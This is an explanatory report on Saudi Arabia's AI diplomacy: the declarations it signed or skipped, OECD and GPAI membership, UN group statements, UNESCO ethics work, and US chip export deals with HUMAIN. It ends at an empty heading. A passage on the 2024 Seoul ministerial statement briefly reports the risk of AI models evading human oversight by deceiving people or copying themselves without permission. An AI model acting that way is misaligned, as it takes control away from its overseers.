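# Saudi Arabia's stance in international AI governance and diplomacy

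## Who speaks for Saudi Arabia on AI, and what it has signed

Saudi Arabia is the largest economy in the Arab world and a member of the G20. Its government treats artificial intelligence (AI) as a central part of Vision 2030, the plan to make the country less dependent on oil. Its position in international AI talks is fairly steady. It joins most of the non-binding agreements that governments draw up, wants states to run AI governance, and presses for wider access to compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and use AI models. However, it is not listed as a signatory to the statement of the 2025 Paris summit, which its foreign minister attended, or to two smaller agreements on testing the most capable models.

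### Who acts abroad

The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) usually speaks for Saudi Arabia on AI. A royal decree created it in August 2019 and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it, according to Indiplomacy's *SDAIA spearheads Kingdom's rise in global AI governance bodies*, which draws on the state-run Saudi Press Agency. Its president, Abdullah Alghamdi, has repeatedly represented the kingdom at AI summits. At home, SDAIA both writes rules and promotes the industry. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) lists its guidelines on generative AI and deepfakes and its accreditation of more than 45 Saudi AI companies. In Arab News' *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services*, SDAIA executive Abdullah Al-Khodairi described this combination to reporters as a strength, crediting a single model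 that links policy, regulation and implementation. This combination also means that the official who presents Saudi AI ethics to foreign audiences runs an agency with a stake in the sector's growth.

The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT), under Abdullah Alswaha, looks for partners. In Paris in July 2025, Alswaha discussed joint laboratories and researcher exchanges with the head of INRIA, France's national institute for digital sciences, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi minister holds strategic AI and tech talks with French institutions* (2025). The telecoms regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), has a narrower, more technical role, mainly in bodies that deal with networks and spectrum, such as the International Telecommunication Union.

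The foreign ministry is responsible for votes and treaty language, so a speech by Alghamdi is not enough to tell how the kingdom will vote. The ministry's missions to the UN in New York and Geneva negotiate resolutions and sometimes speak for the whole Arab Group of states. The ministry also takes over when an agreement carries political weight. Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Saudi Arabia announced strategic Artificial Intelligence partnership* (2025) records that the ministry, not SDAIA, signed an AI partnership with the US State Department in November 2025.

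Much of the missions' work on AI now concerns two new UN bodies. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed 40 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for three years. They are to publish a yearly assessment of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings together governments and others, first met in Geneva in July 2026. El Salvador and Estonia were its first co-chairs.

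### The Bletchley Declaration

The best-known AI declaration Saudi Arabia has signed came from the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed it, as did the European Union. The UK government's announcement, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), named nine of the endorsing countries, including Saudi Arabia, France, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates.

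*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is mainly about frontier AI, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, along with some narrower systems that could do comparable harm. It says such models could become dangerous if people deliberately misuse them, or if developers lose control of them because the models do not act as intended. It singles out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories' agenda is to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks, develop national policies in proportion to them, and support an international network of safety research.

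Saudi Arabia gave up very little by signing, because none of this obliges anyone to do anything specific. The governments "resolve", "encourage", "welcome" and "note". They set no limits on models, no deadlines, no reporting duties and no inspections, and they do not promise to found safety institutes. National policies "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which leaves each government to decide what counts as compliance. The heaviest responsibility falls on the developers of frontier models, who in 2023 were overwhelmingly American, with some British and Chinese competitors.

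Saudi Arabia gained a seat at the talks. Arab News' *Experts hail Gulf involvement in groundbreaking AI agreement* (2023) quoted Eric Xing, president of an AI university in Abu Dhabi, who saw the invitation as recognition that the region contributes to the technology as well as consuming it. Another interviewee thought the Gulf states could be useful as neutral parties between Washington and Beijing. Xing called the more alarming accounts of AI risk sensational.

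In his speech at the summit, Alghamdi briefly addressed the declaration's main subject, calling for collaboration and a shared understanding of frontier risks, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia affirms commitment to AI for humanity* (2023). The rest of the speech, in that account, was about adaptation and benefits. He spoke of how AI might change education, and urged experimentation and innovation. He announced a screening system for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, with an accuracy of up to 92%, and described work on detecting breast cancer. He also mentioned a programme with Google Cloud to train 25,000 women worldwide in AI skills. These projects are respectable, but they have little to do with catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

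### Frontier risk since Bletchley

On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release, including for national security risks. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and a group of AI companies, but not Saudi Arabia. The same ten countries and the EU met again at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024 and issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), again without Saudi Arabia. Its absence is weak evidence of reluctance, because China, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates also attended Bletchley but were not in the testing group.

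A day later in Seoul, Saudi Arabia did join a wider text. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU, and is the most specific statement on frontier risk that the kingdom has put its name to. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. The Paris statement contains no such thresholds.

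In the Seoul text, the ministers also looked forward to the final International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a survey of the evidence that the Bletchley summit had commissioned. Fahad Albalawi of SDAIA sat on the report's advisory panel as Saudi Arabia's nominee. This was a real but modest contribution to the scientific side of the Bletchley agenda, since nearly every country at the summit had a seat. Saudi Arabia was not a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes that began work in November 2024. Kenya was, which suggests that wealth and frontier laboratories were not required for membership.

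University research is harder to credit to a government's diplomacy. At King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), Di Wang leads a laboratory for "provable responsible AI", which works on problems such as privacy and robustness in machine learning. This is safety research in the broad sense, but it differs from testing frontier models for the dangers that the Seoul ministers described. Such testing usually requires close cooperation with the companies that build the models.

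### Paris and New Delhi

Saudi Arabia sent a more senior delegation than usual to the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Foreign Minister Prince Faisal bin Farhan led it on behalf of the crown prince, and Alghamdi was a member, according to the Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Alghamdi told a session that the kingdom had presented a pioneering model of AI governance, regionally and globally, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads AI governance on global stage* (2025). However, Saudi Arabia is not on the signatory list of the AI Action Summit (2025), as published by the Canadian prime minister's office, which has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission.

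It is unclear why Saudi Arabia is not on the list of signatories to the Paris summit statement. It may have been aligning itself with Washington, since the United States and Britain also stayed off the list. Discomfort with the statement's call for "human rights based" AI and its mention of gender equality looks like a weak explanation, because China and the United Arab Emirates signed the same words, and four months later Saudi Arabia accepted an OECD text that goes further by referring to democratic values. The omission could also be an administrative lapse. Attending the summit does not count as endorsing the statement, and Saudi accounts of leadership there do not establish that the kingdom signed.

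The February 2026 summit in New Delhi ended with a declaration that 88 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, had adopted when it came out, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Saudi Arabia is number 70 of the 92 names on the Indian foreign ministry's later list for the AI Impact Summit (2026).

The New Delhi text suits the Saudi position better than Bletchley did. It puts affordable access to AI resources first, includes a promise to respect national sovereignty, and repeatedly describes its initiatives as voluntary. It has a short paragraph on security, about industry-led measures and "appropriate policy frameworks", but does not mention frontier AI, catastrophic harm or loss of control. Between 2023 and 2026 the summits moved from the dangers of the most capable models towards development and access.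 The Saudi government's speech at Bletchley was already mostly about benefits, so it did not need to change its message.

### The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

The commitments with the most content come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of 38 mostly rich democracies to which Saudi Arabia does not belong. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first standard on AI that governments agreed among themselves. It asks them to promote five principles:

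- inclusive growth and well-being
- respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Saudi Arabia, which is not an OECD member, adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI through SDAIA in June 2025. Saudi Gazette counted it as one of ten non-member adherents at the time. The recommendation is not legally binding, but adherents make a political commitment that the OECD expects them to do their best to carry out. This is a stronger commitment than the summit declarations involve.

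Adherence allowed Saudi Arabia to join the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments that merged its work with the OECD's in 2024. Saudi Arabia and Malta joined in February 2026, bringing membership to 46 countries, according to the OECD. The EU also takes part. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026) reported that Alghamdi announced the accession in New Delhi and called the kingdom the first Arab member.

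A new member must adhere to the Recommendation, be able to nominate experts, and pay €20,000 a year. It must also show a proactive role in responsible AI "grounded in human rights", at home and abroad, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Existing members decide by consensus, so none of them, including the United States, Britain, France and Germany, blocked the Saudi application. Admission is evidence of political acceptance, but not an independent finding on Saudi conduct, because members decide on an application form and other information that the applicant supplies. As a member, Riyadh now takes part in the consensus decisions on later applicants.

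The table lists Saudi Arabia's main multilateral commitments and the two testing agreements it did not join. Saudi Arabia also adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which is likewise non-binding.

| Date | Forum and text | Legal force | Saudi status | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Non-binding | Endorsed | UK government |
| November 2023 | Bletchley statement on safety testing | Non-binding | Not a participant | UK government |
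| May 2024 | Seoul leaders' statement on safety science | Non-binding | Not a participant | UK government |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Non-binding | Joined | AI Seoul Summit |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Non-binding | Attended, not on the signatory list | AI Action Summit |
| June 2025 | OECD Recommendation on AI | Non-binding, with a political commitment | Adhered | Saudi Gazette |
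| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Voluntary and non-binding | Endorsed | AI Impact Summit |
| February 2026 | GPAI | Membership with conditions and annual dues | Member | OECD |

### "Third in the world" at the OECD

Saudi officials and newspapers often say that the kingdom is third at the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, after the United States and Britain, but they differ on what it is third in. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia third country in the world to join OECD's AI Policy* (2024) reported that Alghamdi, speaking at the Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh in December 2024, said the kingdom was the third country to join. Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA President*, on the same speech, reported that the Observatory ranked the kingdom third for its efforts in AI regulation. By February 2026, Zawya was reporting that the kingdom ranked third in contributions, with more than 60 policies submitted.

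The first version cannot be right in any ordinary sense, because the Observatory is a website with a public database, which the OECD opened in 2020, and countries do not join it as they would join GPAI. In the same month as Alghamdi's speech, the OECD's *National AI policies & strategies* (2021) listed more than 1,000 initiatives from 69 countries and territories, plus the EU.

The second version is mistaken because the number of entries doesn't measure their quality. Governments can file their own entries. The OECD's *One Million Saudi in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the record for a Saudi training scheme, shows that a national contact point added it and an OECD analyst later updated it. Not every entry is a regulation, either. The OECD's Saudi page includes the national AI strategy and a responsible AI policy, but also a translation assistant for pilgrims and a tool that summarises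 foreign rules on medical devices.

The remaining claim, about contributions, is plausible, since a government that files diligently could well have the third-largest number of entries on a given day. But the figure comes from SDAIA, and neither the database's overview nor its Saudi page includes a ranking. Even if the count is correct, it measures how much the kingdom has reported to the OECD, not how strict its rules are or whether anyone enforces them.

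## The Saudi government's case: wider access to AI, national control of the rules

The Saudi government says that a handful of countries and companies control most of the world's advanced AI, and few UN delegations dispute this. It argues that developing countries should get fair access to compute, data and expertise, and that every state should decide for itself how to regulate AI. It also offers the country's location, networks and energy as a way to close the gap in access.

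### The Arab Group statement of June 2026

Saudi diplomats made much of this argument in one short speech on 19 June 2026. The co-chairs of the Scientific Panel, the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, were briefing the General Assembly in New York, and Saudi Arabia replied for the Arab Group. In the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), a machine-made transcript, the group calls for global AI governance that rests on consensus among member states and allows for their different priorities and levels of development. It then makes four points:

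- States have a sovereign right to set their own AI policies.
- Developing countries need fair access to technology, infrastructure, compute and data.
- They also need training, research support and transfers of knowledge and technology.
- Ethical frameworks should respect privacy and human rights, while taking into account "cultural specificities" and the values of each state.

The group welcomed continued dialogue with companies, universities and civil society, but wanted member states to keep a crucial role in any future arrangement.

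A good argument for this position is that most governments have no influence over what an American or Chinese laboratory builds. They do have a voice at the UN, where a consensus rule means that richer states can't simply outvote them. A country that imports all its AI also has reason to fear a single global rulebook, because the countries with the most expertise would probably write most of it.

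However, consensus works against the demand for access, because the governments that host the chip designers and the biggest data centres could veto any duty to share. Consensus would also let a government with a poor human rights record block limits on its own use of AI. Letting each state weigh human rights against its own values would leave it to judge its own conduct.

The Arab Group statement is a joint position, with which the UAE Mission to the UN aligned itself at the same meeting, so it is only indirect evidence of what Saudi Arabia would ask for alone. But Saudi officials also make its main points in their own name. At a UNESCO forum hosted by the kingdom in September 2026, Abdullah Alghamdi of SDAIA said that countries should work from common principles and fit their policies to national priorities and cultural contexts, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in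 Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026).

The Saudi Press Agency's version of the June speech, reprinted in Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, on Behalf of the Arab Group, Stresses Shared International Responsibility*, includes a passage on misinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks that is not in the transcript. Ambassador Abdulaziz Alwasil may have skipped it, or the transcription software may have missed it, since the transcript is patchy. The agency's headline is about "addressing AI risks", but almost everything in the transcript is about development, access and sovereignty. Neither version mentions biological weapons or models that evade human oversight, two dangers Saudi Arabia recognised at Seoul in 2024.

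### The G77 statement of the same day

Uruguay had spoken a few minutes earlier for the Group of 77 and China, to which Saudi Arabia also belongs. Both groups wanted training, technology transfer, better access to data and a narrower digital divide.

The clearest difference is over money. The G77 called for affordable and sustainable financing and asked the panel how new forms of it could work in practice. It also asked how to deal with intellectual property barriers. In the transcript, the Arab Group raised neither subject and asked the panel no questions. This may be because its Gulf members would be obvious donors, but the omission is weak evidence of Saudi reluctance. Joint texts are short, the G77 had already raised financing, and Saudi Arabia had co-hosted an event on financing AI training nine months earlier.

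The groups also differed on rules. The G77 called for comprehensive international frameworks that would guarantee developing countries a full part in AI governance. The Arab Group listed the sovereign right of states first and added the proviso about culture, which the G77 statement lacks. The Arab Group also mentioned human rights, which do not appear in the transcript of the G77 statement. The European Union, speaking next, wanted AI to respect human rights and democratic principles, with no exception for national values.

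Many other countries share Saudi Arabia's concerns about sovereignty and culture. At the Global Dialogue in Geneva that July, Zambia spoke for a group of countries that cooperate on AI capacity building. It claimed an equal right for all countries to choose a path suited to their national conditions and to safeguard their "technological sovereignty", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, asked for respect for different languages, values and traditions. But he also said that voluntary principles were not enough and called for auditable rules and usable remedies. His position shows that a government can defend cultural difference and still want binding rules, which the Arab Group's statement does not demand.

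### Three divides and a remedy for each

Alswaha, the communications minister, had made the case for access a year earlier, in July 2025, at the 160th anniversary of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms. MCIT's *Saudi Minister Alswaha Stresses the Importance of Decisive Action, International Cooperation* (2025) summarises his speech, which divided the history of communications into three eras. The analogue era took more than a century to connect 800 million people. The digital era connected 5.5 billion in 50 years but left 2.6 billion offline. In the AI era, he argued, the gaps are in compute, data and algorithms. A few regions hold most of the computing power, many countries have no AI infrastructure, and the Global South has little part in writing the rules.

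Alswaha called unequal access to AI an "existential gap", using a word that AI safety researchers usually reserve for threats to human survival. His focus on access fits the priorities Saudi Arabia had shown since Bletchley.

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists what the kingdom offers for each divide.

Saudi Arabia, in partnership with the state oil company Aramco, has delivered an "inference node", a data centre that runs trained AI models. The ITU's summary describes it as serving 70% of Asia, Europe and Africa at low cost. This is a Saudi claim, and the 70% probably refers to the share of people the site could reach rather than the share who use it.

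On algorithms, the kingdom has developed ALLAM, which it calls the most powerful Arabic large language model, and is working to reduce bias and hallucination, in which models generate false information. This is the most natural of the three remedies, because developers have long served English better than Arabic and a good Arabic model could be useful from Morocco to Iraq.

On data, the Saudi government offers a draft Global AI Hub Law, on which it has held a public consultation. The law is meant to give innovators abroad a legal safe harbour for using the region's computing power and data. It could attract foreign customers to Saudi data centres, but it is less clear how it would give a poor country the data it lacks.

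Alswaha wanted partnerships under the ITU to work on closing these gaps. The ITU suits the Saudi position because only governments vote there, although companies and universities can take part.

His diagnosis has held up well. When the Scientific Panel presented its preliminary report at the Global Dialogue in July 2026, one member said that a couple of economies hold most AI infrastructure and leading models, and that most countries have no part in setting standards, according to the United Nations transcript. Secretary-General António Guterres told the same session that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the previous year, and called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison. Mohamed Menfi, head of Libya's Presidential Council, said that Africa has fewer than 2% of the world's data centres.

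### What Saudi Arabia said at the Global Dialogue

Alswaha led the Saudi delegation to Geneva, which also included Alghamdi and representatives of the Saudi Human Rights Commission, according to MCIT's *Saudi Arabia to Participate with Ministerial Delegation in Global AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that he said in his speech that the kingdom was working to link West with East and North with South, and that it could do so because of its location, its reliable digital infrastructure and its leading position in energy. He also described Saudi Arabia as the centre of the Arab and Islamic world, committed to building language models for a large share of humanity.

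His boldest proposal was that governments should move on from discussing internet access as a human right and make AI access one. He did not explain, in that report, who would have to provide it. If the duty falls on each person's own government, the poorest states would owe their citizens something they can't afford. If it falls on the countries with the compute, Saudi Arabia would be among those with obligations. Privacy and free expression, the rights that usually come up in debates about AI and the state, limit what a government may do, whereas a right of access mainly requires someone to supply a service.

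The need to bridge AI divides was a popular theme at the meeting, which drew delegations from 163 countries. The co-chairs' summary lists it among the recurring themes, along with human rights and the protection of children, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

### UNESCO and the Riyadh ethics centre

Saudi Arabia has done its most sustained institutional work on AI ethics with UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics gives Riyadh a standard that 193 countries adopted and that each carries out at home.

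The main Saudi contribution is ICAIRE, the ethics centre in Riyadh. It is a "category 2" centre, meaning it works under UNESCO's auspices but is not part of UNESCO. Its tasks are to raise awareness of AI ethics and advise on AI policy in line with the recommendation, according to Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Supports Saudi Arabia's Leadership in Shaping Global AI Ethics*. By February 2025 it had held several events with the Arab League and the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), the bloc of six Gulf monarchies. These brought together more than 100 experts from 28 countries and institutions, Alghamdi told the Paris summit in the speech Arab News reported. He also said the kingdom had launched an Arabic-language observatory of AI policies and incidents for the Middle East. If SDAIA keeps it up to date, it could be useful to smaller Arab governments, because much of the material on AI policy is in English.

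In September 2026 ICAIRE and SDAIA hosted UNESCO's fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Riyadh. ICAIRE, UNESCO and another research centre also called for papers for a research workshop linked to the forum, according to IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2026* (2026).

The forum's closed ministerial session adopted a joint declaration, according to the Senegalese press agency's article *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (allAfrica, 2026), which is based on a Saudi Press Agency report. The ministers and officials wanted countries to keep building on the 2021 recommendation. They asked UNESCO to do more to help member states develop national strategies that suit their circumstances, cultures and languages. They also called for particular attention to developing countries, notably in Africa, and for narrower gaps in access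 to AI capacity and infrastructure.

The declaration is very close to what the Arab Group said in June, with an African emphasis. It shows that Riyadh can gather some 60 ministers and international representatives around its preferred wording and get UNESCO to co-chair the session. In the Senegalese account, though, the declaration consists of appeals, with no sums, deadlines or named recipients.

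Senior UN officials have praised the kingdom's role. UNESCO's director-general, Khaled El-Enany, welcomed its efforts on ethical AI in Alriyadh Daily's *UNESCO Director-General Values Partnership with Saudi Arabia*. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, commended its support for the UN's development goals in Saudi Gazette's *Senior UN official highlights Saudi Arabia's role in global AI* (2025). Both reports come from Saudi newspapers, and both men had diplomatic reasons to be gracious, El-Enany to the host of his forum and Gill to a visiting official. Their praise therefore confirms little more than that the UN values the partnership.

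### The Riyadh Charter and the regional bodies

Saudi Arabia has more influence over texts on AI in the Islamic world than at the UN. In September 2024 it launched the Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic World with ICESCO, an educational, scientific and cultural organisation of Muslim-majority and other Islamic-bloc states. Alriyadh Daily reported that all 53 member states approved the charter. ICESCO calls it a guiding framework, so governments commit to a direction but write their own rules.

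The charter followed a consultation in Riyadh by the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI. In Paris, Alghamdi described the consultation as the body's largest, with representatives from more than 53 Islamic countries. He linked both the consultation and the charter to the aim of keeping AI in line with Islamic values. This is the positive side of the phrase "cultural specificities", since companies in California and China make most of the leading models, and people elsewhere have good reason to want a say in how those systems handle religion, family life and language. Fifty-three governments have approved the charter, which is some evidence that this concern extends well beyond Saudi Arabia.

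However, unanimity was fairly easy to achieve because the charter requires as little of governments as the summit declarations do. Changes to member states' laws or procurement rules because of the charter would be more informative, but ICESCO's praise for it, as given in the Saudi report, includes no examples.

In Geneva, Alswaha also pointed to the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh that Saudi Arabia helped to found. He said it helps give more than a billion people access to the best AI capabilities. That figure appears to be the total population of the member countries, and those people probably do not all have such access.

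### What has reached other countries

A state that claims to link North and South should be able to show what the South has received. The strongest evidence would show how many hours of compute or how much money a named country received, how many of its people were trained, or which model is in use in one of its public services.

Compute is the most important item, but it is poorly documented. Neither the ITU's summary nor the ministry's account of Alswaha's speech names a developing country that uses the Saudi node, or gives a price or volume. The node may well have customers in Africa and Asia. But being within its reach is of little use to a clinic in Niger that lacks a good connection, staff who can use the service or money to pay for it.

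A country that rents computing capacity in Saudi Arabia gets access, perhaps at a better price, but it still depends on a foreign supplier. Ressa told the General Assembly in June that the Global South knows best how it feels to rely on technology that outsiders make and run and that it cannot examine, according to the United Nations transcript. Uruguay made a related point for the G77 in Geneva, saying that the next divide would increasingly be about the capacity to shape, develop and govern the technology. Training researchers and regulators does more to build that capacity than remote access to a data centre, which does little.

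The most definite figure on training is still the target for the Google Cloud programme for women that Alghamdi mentioned at Bletchley, and it does not show how many trainees would come from developing countries. ICAIRE held its meetings with the Arab League and the GCC, and some of the 100 or so experts probably took useful ideas home, but this is only as much help as a conference can give. ALLAM may matter more, because other Arabic-speaking countries could use it instead of building their own model, if the terms and price suit them.

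Riyadh has come closest to the G77's main demand on financing. In September 2025 Saudi Arabia, Kenya and ICAIRE held an event at the UN in New York that built on the secretary-general's report on voluntary financing for AI capacity building. Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event* presents it as a step towards a global network for this work. By July 2026, Guterres said, more than 20 states had nominated centres for a UN-supported network. The event may have helped, but it did not itself provide any funds.

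More may have arrived than this record shows, because development loans, university places and ordinary commercial contracts can all spread AI without appearing in a minister's speech. But the examples the government itself promotes are mostly capacity inside Saudi Arabia, and meetings and texts about sharing it. Guterres told the Global Dialogue that he would shortly send the General Assembly his recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. Whether Saudi Arabia contributes to that fund may be a better test, since a contribution would have an amount, a date and, in time, a list of recipients.

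## The case that chips and investment come first: agreements with the US, the UK, China and others

Another reading of Saudi AI diplomacy is that the kingdom mainly wants advanced chips, foreign capital and technology partners. On this view, its talk of ethics and fair access helps by making it acceptable as a customer for American chip companies and as a host for other countries' data.

Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at a Washington think tank, provides much of the material for this argument. In the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), he describes American chip sales to the Gulf as part of a wider "compute diplomacy". In his account, the US government approves large data centres in the Gulf, American AI and cloud companies use them to serve customers in Asia and Africa, and the Gulf's AI industry stays tied to American technology. Saudi Arabia's offer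 to link North and South fits this plan, because American companies would sell to the South from Saudi data centres.

Soliman was writing about American policy and did not discuss why Saudi Arabia hosts ethics forums or speaks for the Arab Group. The claim that the kingdom does this governance work mainly to get chips is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one. Saudi Arabia wants a large AI industry, which needs chips the country cannot make, and the US government decides whether it may buy the best ones.

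### The agreement with the United States

The two governments reached their deal in stages. In May 2025, when President Donald Trump visited Riyadh, Saudi Arabia pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). That week Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced a first shipment of 18,000 chips for HUMAIN, a state-backed Saudi AI company.

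In November 2025 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman went to Washington and raised the pledge to almost $1 trillion, which is not far below the country's yearly economic output. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit gives no schedule for the pledge. It also announces a defence agreement, a framework on critical minerals, a declaration on civil nuclear energy and a memorandum of understanding on AI, which gives the kingdom access to leading American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence".

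Foreign Minister Prince Faisal bin Farhan and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, which is probably the same agreement under another name. Their joint statement, in Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, the US Issue Joint Statement*, covers the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI applications, infrastructure, national capabilities and investment. Saudi Arabia contributes land, energy and location, and the United States contributes its technology companies. The two ministers wanted to build data centre clusters to serve "local, regional, and global demand".

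The joint statement contains nothing about AI ethics, model testing or international rules. The memorandum may go further, but its full text does not seem to be public. Kelley's *U.S. and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* reports that the White House had no more details to offer when a reporter asked. Such a memorandum usually creates no legal duty, and neither the fact sheet nor the joint statement describes a way to enforce it.

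The export approval has more force. On 19 November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed HUMAIN and G42 of the United Arab Emirates to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) confirms the date and the separate quotas. According to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the department's export control bureau will monitor them continuously.

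The department's statement did not list the requirements. Two months later, Soliman urged it to publish them and suggested that clear standards would cover the physical security of sites, cybersecurity and leaks of technology to restricted countries. He also wanted a fixed timetable between approval and delivery, because advanced chips quickly lose their advantage when delivery is delayed.

These conditions are good evidence for the chips-first reading. Saudi diplomats insist at the UN that each state has a sovereign right to set its own AI policies, yet in its dealings with Washington the kingdom lets its main AI company report to a foreign regulator, under terms that outsiders cannot read. The kingdom does not give up its right to make laws by accepting a seller's terms, but it does show that it will accept outside supervision when the reward is large enough.

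### What HUMAIN has received

HUMAIN plans to use far more chips than its export licence allows, and it may not yet have received all the chips the licence covers. The table lists plans, permission, financing and working equipment separately. GPUs are the processors that do most of the computing in AI, and megawatts (MW) measure the power a data centre draws.

| Date | Step | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
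| May 2025 | First Nvidia supply to HUMAIN | 18,000 GPUs, within a plan for up to 500 MW over five years | Plan |
| November 2025 | HUMAIN's three-year plan with Nvidia | Up to 600,000 GPUs or related systems, in Saudi Arabia and the US | Plan |
| November 2025 | US export approval | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips | Permission, with conditions |
| August 2026 | AMD chips with Cisco networking | Part of a project meant to start at 100 MW | Running |
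| October 2026 | Expanded plan with Nvidia | About 27,000 GPUs, up to 84 MW | Plan, first systems due from late 2026 |
| November 2026 | State loan for GPUs | About 25 MW | Loan agreement signed |

Soliman estimates that a one-gigawatt site needs roughly 500,000 chips, so the licence covers about 7% of that number. It covers less than 6% of the 600,000 GPUs in HUMAIN's plan, although those meant for sites in the United States would not need an export licence.

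The clearest delivery so far came from Nvidia's rival AMD. On 31 August 2026, AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN announced that a system using AMD's MI355X chips was live in Saudi Arabia and serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington* had listed a project by the same three companies with a planned first stage of 100 MW. Amazon's cloud project in the kingdom was also due to launch in 2026, according to Combs's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026).

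It is harder to tell how many Nvidia chips have arrived under the licence. In October 2026 HUMAIN announced plans for up to 84 MW of AI capacity, starting with about 6,000 GPUs in the last quarter of the year. About 21,000 of a newer type should follow in mid-2027 if the parties reach final agreements. HUMAIN did not say whether this capacity adds to its earlier targets or counts towards them, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

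An unnamed American customer is to get 50 MW of the new capacity. That leaves at most 34 MW for everyone else, including any users in the developing countries on whose behalf Saudi ministers ask for compute. This makes commercial sense because a large American tenant brings steady income and probably reassures US regulators. But it fits Soliman's account of the Gulf as an extension of the American AI industry better than the idea that Saudi Arabia is providing a public service for the Global South.

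The Saudi state is paying for much of the expansion. Aramco bought 49% of HUMAIN, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). A week later, the National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend the company up to $667 million. Up to $293 million of the loan is for GPUs, and up to $373 million is for substations and power lines that could support one gigawatt. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) interprets the split as a bet that power connections will soon be scarcer than chips. If so, power supply as well as export licences will limit what the kingdom can build.

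Access to American chips remains important to Saudi Arabia, but American politics makes it less certain. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had dealt personally with Gulf leaders, left the company amid a scandal. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, asked two analysts about the effects. Soliman thought the Gulf deals would survive because they are based on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but to focus more on compliance and on how customers use its chips. Some members of Congress also want to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. This uncertainty gives Riyadh a strong reason to look like a reliable partner to Washington, whatever it believes about global rules.

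### Britain and other partners

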